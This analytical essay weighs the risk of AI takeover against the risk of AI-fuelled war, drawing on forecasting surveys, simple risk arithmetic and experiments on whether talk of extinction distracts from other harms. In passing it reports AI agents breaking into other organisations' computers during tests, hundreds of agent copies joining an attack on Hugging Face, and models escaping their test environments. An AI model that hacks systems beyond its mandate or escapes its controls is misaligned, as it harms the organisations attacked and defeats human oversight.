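On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views and listed similar estimates from more famous people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton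 (10 to 20 percent) and Elon Musk (up to 20 percent).

Several journalists replied that the danger lay elsewhere. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objected that reporters had treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities simply because they build the technology. He argued that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate for years, helped by old stories about intelligent machines and by the myth of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he had argued that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

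Ball has a point about expertise. An estimate of extinction risk depends on how governments would react and how a disease would spread, as well as on how models behave, and an AI researcher may know little about the first two. But a claim can be true even if the person making it has an interest in it, and it is hard to say what Hubinger's interest was. Many people took his post for a blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But he had also said that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control, which could put investors off. Insiders also disagree about the danger. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

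Ball's suspicion also applies to the other danger, since Transformer accuses the tech industry of using the story of a race with China in its lobbying. Anyone who discounts warnings of extinction because they suit the industry should be equally wary of claims about the race.

Biddle complains instead that nobody has explained clearly how a language model could end humanity, while the false report about the Chinese ship was a real event that could have led to extinction. He thinks few people ask the Department of Defense the questions they ask about rogue AI.

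A real near miss is better evidence than an imagined one, but Biddle exaggerates the importance of the ship boarding that almost happened, which was a long way from nuclear war and even further from extinction. He also treats evidence about loss of control differently. He compares the tests in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers to a guided missile that veered off course. That comparison is fair, but it makes the break-ins near misses too. By his reasoning about the boarding, the break-ins, which did happen, should count as a reason to worry about control.

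His claim that the danger is neglected is better supported, at least for the public, but specialists have not ignored it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports on a survey of 111 national security practitioners, of whom 54 percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The military risk they ranked highest was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could manage.

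In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) worries much more about people using AI to hurt each other than about AI itself threatening humanity. He believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight back with similarly powerful AI systems on their side.

Carlsmith's objection that intelligence doesn't supply good aims applies to the first reason. The second is better, but it assumes that the defending systems are aligned. Systems that companies train in similar ways could have similar failures. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some copies refused to take part, but hundreds joined in. Franzen still supports international agreements and cooperation between companies on AI security. His fear is also much wider than a war between great powers, because his "fellow humans using AI" include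 criminals and oppressive governments.

In *Is AI About to Destroy Humanity?*, Feffer (2026) considers the suggestion that developers should give every AI system a rule against harming people. He says the difficulty is that armed forces are already using AI to help them kill. This is a good reason not to assign the two dangers to separate groups of experts. A company could sell one model to hospitals and another to the army, but it would have to keep the army model's training from affecting the hospital model.

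### How likely each danger is

None of this would help a foundation decide how to spend its next ten million dollars, because it needs to know how likely each catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much difference the money would make.

The percentages people quoted in September are a poor guide to the first of these. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, points out that we know the odds in a lottery because we know how the tickets are distributed. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. He doesn't mind people giving a number as long as everyone understands that it expresses how confident they feel. Hinton himself told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

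Forecasts of war have the same problem. In March 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. LeCun may be right that nuclear war is more likely than an AI catastrophe, but nobody can measure either probability.

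Few surveys separate AI takeover from war, but one that Martin draws on does. In August 2020, 75 AI safety and governance researchers were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely different causes were. The median researcher gave a total of 50 percent to three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals, and the median for a war made possible by AI was between 10 and 12.5 percent. That would make misaligned AI four or five times as likely as war to be the cause. But the answers varied widely, and at least one person put war at 70 percent or more. The estimates also exclude wars that fall short of existential catastrophe, such as one that kills three billion people but leaves the rest able to rebuild.

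The newer surveys are larger, but they combine causes we would like to separate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about nuclear war from any cause. A survey by the University of Queensland and MIT (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI.

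| Who answered | When | What they were forecasting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 | Median of 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |
| National security practitioners (Institute for Security and Technology) | April–July 2026 | AI causes at least 10 million deaths by 2050 | 40% of them thought the chance was at least 5% |
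| Experts on AI and policy (University of Queensland) | Published June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe of a given kind by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 kinds |
| Nuclear experts (Williams and colleagues) | Published 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045 | Median of 5% |
| Superforecasters (Williams and colleagues) | Published 2024 | The same | Median of 1% |

The rows concern different events, so their figures are not directly comparable. The third row looks the most alarming, and Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20 percent chance that, within five years, AI would become dangerously capable with weapons or do enough harm to kill millions. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the experts' definition of a catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than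 100 billion dollars in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. An event could therefore qualify without killing anyone if it caused financial losses as large as Hurricane Katrina's, which exceeded 100 billion dollars.

The first row includes both dangers. Some forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI is becoming so entangled with everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Forecasters might disagree about whether a nuclear war that began with a chatbot's mistake counts as "AI-related."

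Shares of respondents can also be mistaken for probabilities. In late 2025 the Atlantic Council surveyed 447 experts on world affairs, and its *Global Foresight 2036* reports that more than 40 percent expected another world war within ten years. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", the average probability across all respondents could be anything from about 20 percent, if the pessimists thought war barely more likely than not and everyone else thought it impossible, to about 70 percent, if the pessimists were certain and the others nearly undecided. The world war also didn't have to involve AI.

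The older forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament on threats to humanity that ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The forecasters could not have known that four years later AI agents would be breaking into companies by themselves.

### Estimating AI's part in a nuclear war

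Working through one cause of war gives a rough idea of AI's contribution to the risk. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 percent and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, from 5 to 10 percent. If the overall risk is 5 percent, the risk without an invasion must be about 3.3 percent.

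Suppose that the contest over AI raises the chance of an invasion from 25 to 35 percent. The overall risk would become 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 3.3, or about 5.7 percent, so AI would have added 0.7 percentage points by this route alone. The ten-point increase is invented, and someone who thinks China's plans for Taiwan have nothing to do with chips should put it at zero. Medians from different questions also don't always fit together this neatly. But critics can at least see which number in the estimate they disagree with.

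The same experts gave less support to another route, in which submarines carrying nuclear missiles become easier to detect. This is one of the main ways AI might upset deterrence, but the median respondent didn't change their forecast when considering it. Perhaps they shared Fearon's view that finding some submarines falls far short of destroying all of them in time.

### Why overlapping risks don't add up

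Suppose that over some period there is a 3 percent chance of an AI takeover that would happen even without rivalry, a 2 percent chance of a war that would happen even if every AI obeyed, and a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that requires both rivalry and a disobedient AI. If only one of these can happen, the total risk is 7 percent.

An alignment specialist could truthfully say that unintended aims are involved in 5 percentage points of risk, and a diplomacy specialist that rivalry is involved in 4. Adding these figures gives 9 percent, which overstates the total risk because it counts the mixed catastrophe twice.

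The larger figures are still the right starting point for deciding what to work on, though. Fully solving alignment would remove 5 points of risk, and fully ending the rivalry would remove 4, because either would prevent the mixed catastrophe. Once one has succeeded, the other removes less risk. If alignment is solved first, ending the rivalry removes only the remaining 2 points. So if two organisations each promise donors the full benefit of their own work, their promises add up to more than they could achieve together.

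The rate of AI progress affects the two dangers differently. AI experts put the risk from autonomous AI by 2050 at 5 percent if progress is rapid and 1 percent if it is slow, or 3 percent overall if the two are equally likely. Slow progress would also make AI less useful in war, but governments could still fight over a superintelligence they wrongly believed was imminent. Funding for preventing war is therefore partly a safeguard against mistaken expectations about AI.

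### How bad each would be

Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The same reduction in the chance of a war that killed three billion people would save three million, so by this measure preventing extinction is a bit less than three times as valuable.

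But this counts only people who are alive now. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Someone who agrees with him will care a great deal about whether a war could kill everyone.

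Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger, as smoke blocked the sunlight and harvests failed. The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people this way, which is most of humanity. But the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that even in a severe nuclear winter, places such as New Zealand and south-eastern Australia could probably grow enough food to survive with most of their technology. He put the chance of nuclear war causing an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. A war fought with engineered diseases, like Martin's "60 Second War", might be harder to survive, because disease can spread from one survivor to another, whereas smoke thins out over time.

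Forecasters made a similar distinction in 2022. The median superforecaster thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. Which danger ranked higher therefore depended on how bad an outcome was being forecast.

Ord argues that even people who care mainly about humanity's long-term future should not ignore war, because it also raises the risk of other catastrophes. Countries that are at war, or preparing for one, build dangerous technology in a hurry and stop cooperating on everything else. To estimate the size of this effect, he compares the total existential risk this century with what would remain if we knew that the great powers would not go to war with each other. He guesses that about a tenth of the risk would disappear. Since he put the total at 1 in 6, that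 is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his figure for nuclear war as a direct cause.

The earlier numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose a war has a 5 percent chance of ending in extinction or permanent ruin, and a takeover or a mixed catastrophe has a 95 percent chance.

| | Chance that it happens | Chance of permanent ruin from it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover without rivalry | 3% | 2.85% |
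| War with obedient AI | 2% | 0.1% |
| Mixed catastrophe | 2% | 1.9% |

On these figures, solving alignment would remove 4.75 percentage points and ending the rivalry would remove 2, so alignment is 2.4 times as important. Comparing only the first two rows makes takeover more than 28 times as important as war, but this leaves out the third row, which ending the rivalry would also remove. Nearly all the long-term value of peace comes from preventing governments from being careless with AI.

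Ord's 1.7 points overlap with his 1 in 10 for AI in the same way, so adding them would count some of the risk twice. His figures are guesses, as he says, and they predate the AI systems of the past few years. He could be wrong about the size of the effect and still be right that a war harms humanity's prospects more than the deaths it directly causes do.

### How much more work would help

The bigger danger isn't always the better one to work on. If thousands of people are already working on it, they have probably done the easiest and most useful things.

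Suppose a danger would have a probability of *R* if nobody worked on it, and that *E* units of effort reduce the probability to *R* × *h* ÷ (*h* + *E*). *h* is the effort needed to halve the risk, so a higher *h* means the risk is harder to reduce. The next unit of effort then lowers the probability by about *R* × *h* ÷ (*h* + *E*)².

| | *R* | *h* | *E* | Remaining risk | Removed by the next unit |
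|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 5% | 50 | 150 | 1.25% | 0.00625 points |
| War | 2% | 50 | 50 | 1% | 0.01 points |
| War, if it is harder to prevent | 2% | 200 | 50 | 1.6% | 0.0064 points |

All these numbers are invented. Takeover starts as the larger risk and remains so after all the work on it, but in the second row another unit of effort does 60 percent more good on war than on takeover. If war is four times as hard to prevent, as in the third row, that advantage almost disappears. Someone could therefore agree with every estimate of the risks and still give the wrong advice about funding because they were wrong about *h*.

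We can also use the formula to find the best way to divide 200 units of effort between takeover and war when *h* is 50 for both.

| Effort on takeover | Effort on war | Total remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 3.00% |
| 150 | 50 | 2.25% |
| 134 | 66 | 2.22% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.33% |
| 0 | 200 | 5.40% |

The best split of attention is about two to one, but anything between equal shares and three to one is nearly as good. Giving either danger no attention is the serious mistake. People who disagree about the probabilities may therefore not need to agree on them very closely to choose a good split.

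The formula assumes that each unit of effort achieves less than the one before. That seems reasonable for research, but with a treaty, later units may achieve more. Inspecting data centres in only one of two countries is nearly useless, so the first few years of preparation might bring no benefit until the last country signs. If a measure reduces both dangers, both reductions should count. With the figures in the first table, a unit of work on verifying limits that removed 0.005 points of takeover risk and 0.006 points of war risk would achieve more than a unit spent on either danger alone.

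The real value of *E* is hard to estimate, partly because much of the useful work is done for other reasons. AI companies pay for some alignment research because customers want reliable products, and armies try to prevent false alarms because they don't want to shoot down their own aircraft. A donor will usually achieve more by paying for things that nobody can sell, such as independent testing or talks between Chinese and American experts.

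Williams and colleagues provide at least some evidence about what money could achieve against nuclear war. They asked participants to estimate how much each of six policies would reduce the risk, and how much more likely governments would be to adopt it if someone spent 500 million dollars to get it adopted. The most popular policy was a secure network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to talk in a crisis. The next was for each of these states to carry out a "failsafe review" of how it might use a nuclear weapon by accident or mistake.

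| | Risk of catastrophe by 2045 | Cut in risk from the policy | Chance of adoption without and with the money | Risk removed by the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network, experts | 5% | 25% | 15% → 25% | 0.125 points |
| Crisis network, superforecasters | 1% | 15% | 10% → 18% | 0.012 points |
| Failsafe reviews, experts | 5% | 20% | 15% → 30% | 0.15 points |
| Failsafe reviews, superforecasters | 1% | 10% | 7% → 10% | 0.003 points |

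The last column is the product of the other figures, so it is only as reliable as the medians behind it. Money for the crisis network is 10 times as effective under the experts' estimates as under the superforecasters', and money for the reviews is 50 times as effective. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but they have chosen to spend their careers on the problem, and the superforecasters have better records on other questions. A cautious donor might use a figure in between.

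If the chance of an AI takeover is 5 percent, spending the money on alignment instead would have to cut that chance by one fortieth to remove as much risk as the experts expect the crisis network to remove. No one knows whether it could. The comparison also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, even though the nuclear catastrophe is defined as one that kills at least 10 million people.

The choice of policy within each field may matter as much as the split between fields. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), an announcement of a talk on the same survey, mentions that participants thought relatively little of two widely discussed ideas, promising never to use nuclear weapons first and ending the American president's sole authority to launch them. Summits between rival states made no difference to the median forecast. This is discouraging for anyone who expects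 much from the Trump–Xi meetings, although the finding would not apply to a summit that produced a working crisis network.

Individuals also have to consider what they are good at. Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and later set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. That doesn't mean he should become a diplomat, since he would be starting again in a profession where his greatest talent was of little use.

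### Whether attention is a fixed sum

Biddle and Ball both assume that fear of extinction distracts from something more important. This charge predates the events of 2026. *Big bang, low bar* notes that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the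 writing style consistent across topics.

Reading the items about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But it didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms too. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

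One result, probably a fluke, did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It didn't appear in the third and largest experiment, which tested for it again.

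These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about anything else. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them to support the broader claim in its title. Some events in 2026 fit that claim. Beijing was evidently able to worry about a rival's AI and about AI that nobody controls at the same time. Gunitsky notes that within days, China's minister of state security wrote about the dangers of American AI to Chinese infrastructure, and China's internet regulator warned of models escaping from their test environments.

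However, Biddle's complaint is about war, and the experiments did not include war among the immediate harms. War may compete with extinction more directly than bias or lost jobs do, because both involve mass death and an editor may have room for only one such story. Participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, whereas the panic of September 2026 lasted weeks.

A bigger limitation is that people could rate every danger highly. Worry may have no limit, but a Senate committee that spends a morning on rogue AI can't spend that morning on false intelligence reports. The total time available is nearly fixed in any given month, though it can grow over several years, since an alarmed public may persuade Congress to hire more staff.

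Attention also doesn't always lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children worked best. If that result holds, stories about extinction may divert less effort from other causes than their critics fear, but they may also help less in preventing extinction than Coxon hoped.

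Researchers could test Biddle's complaint by repeating the experiments with headlines about AI and war. They could also ask participants to divide a fixed budget among the dangers, so that giving more to one would mean giving less to another.
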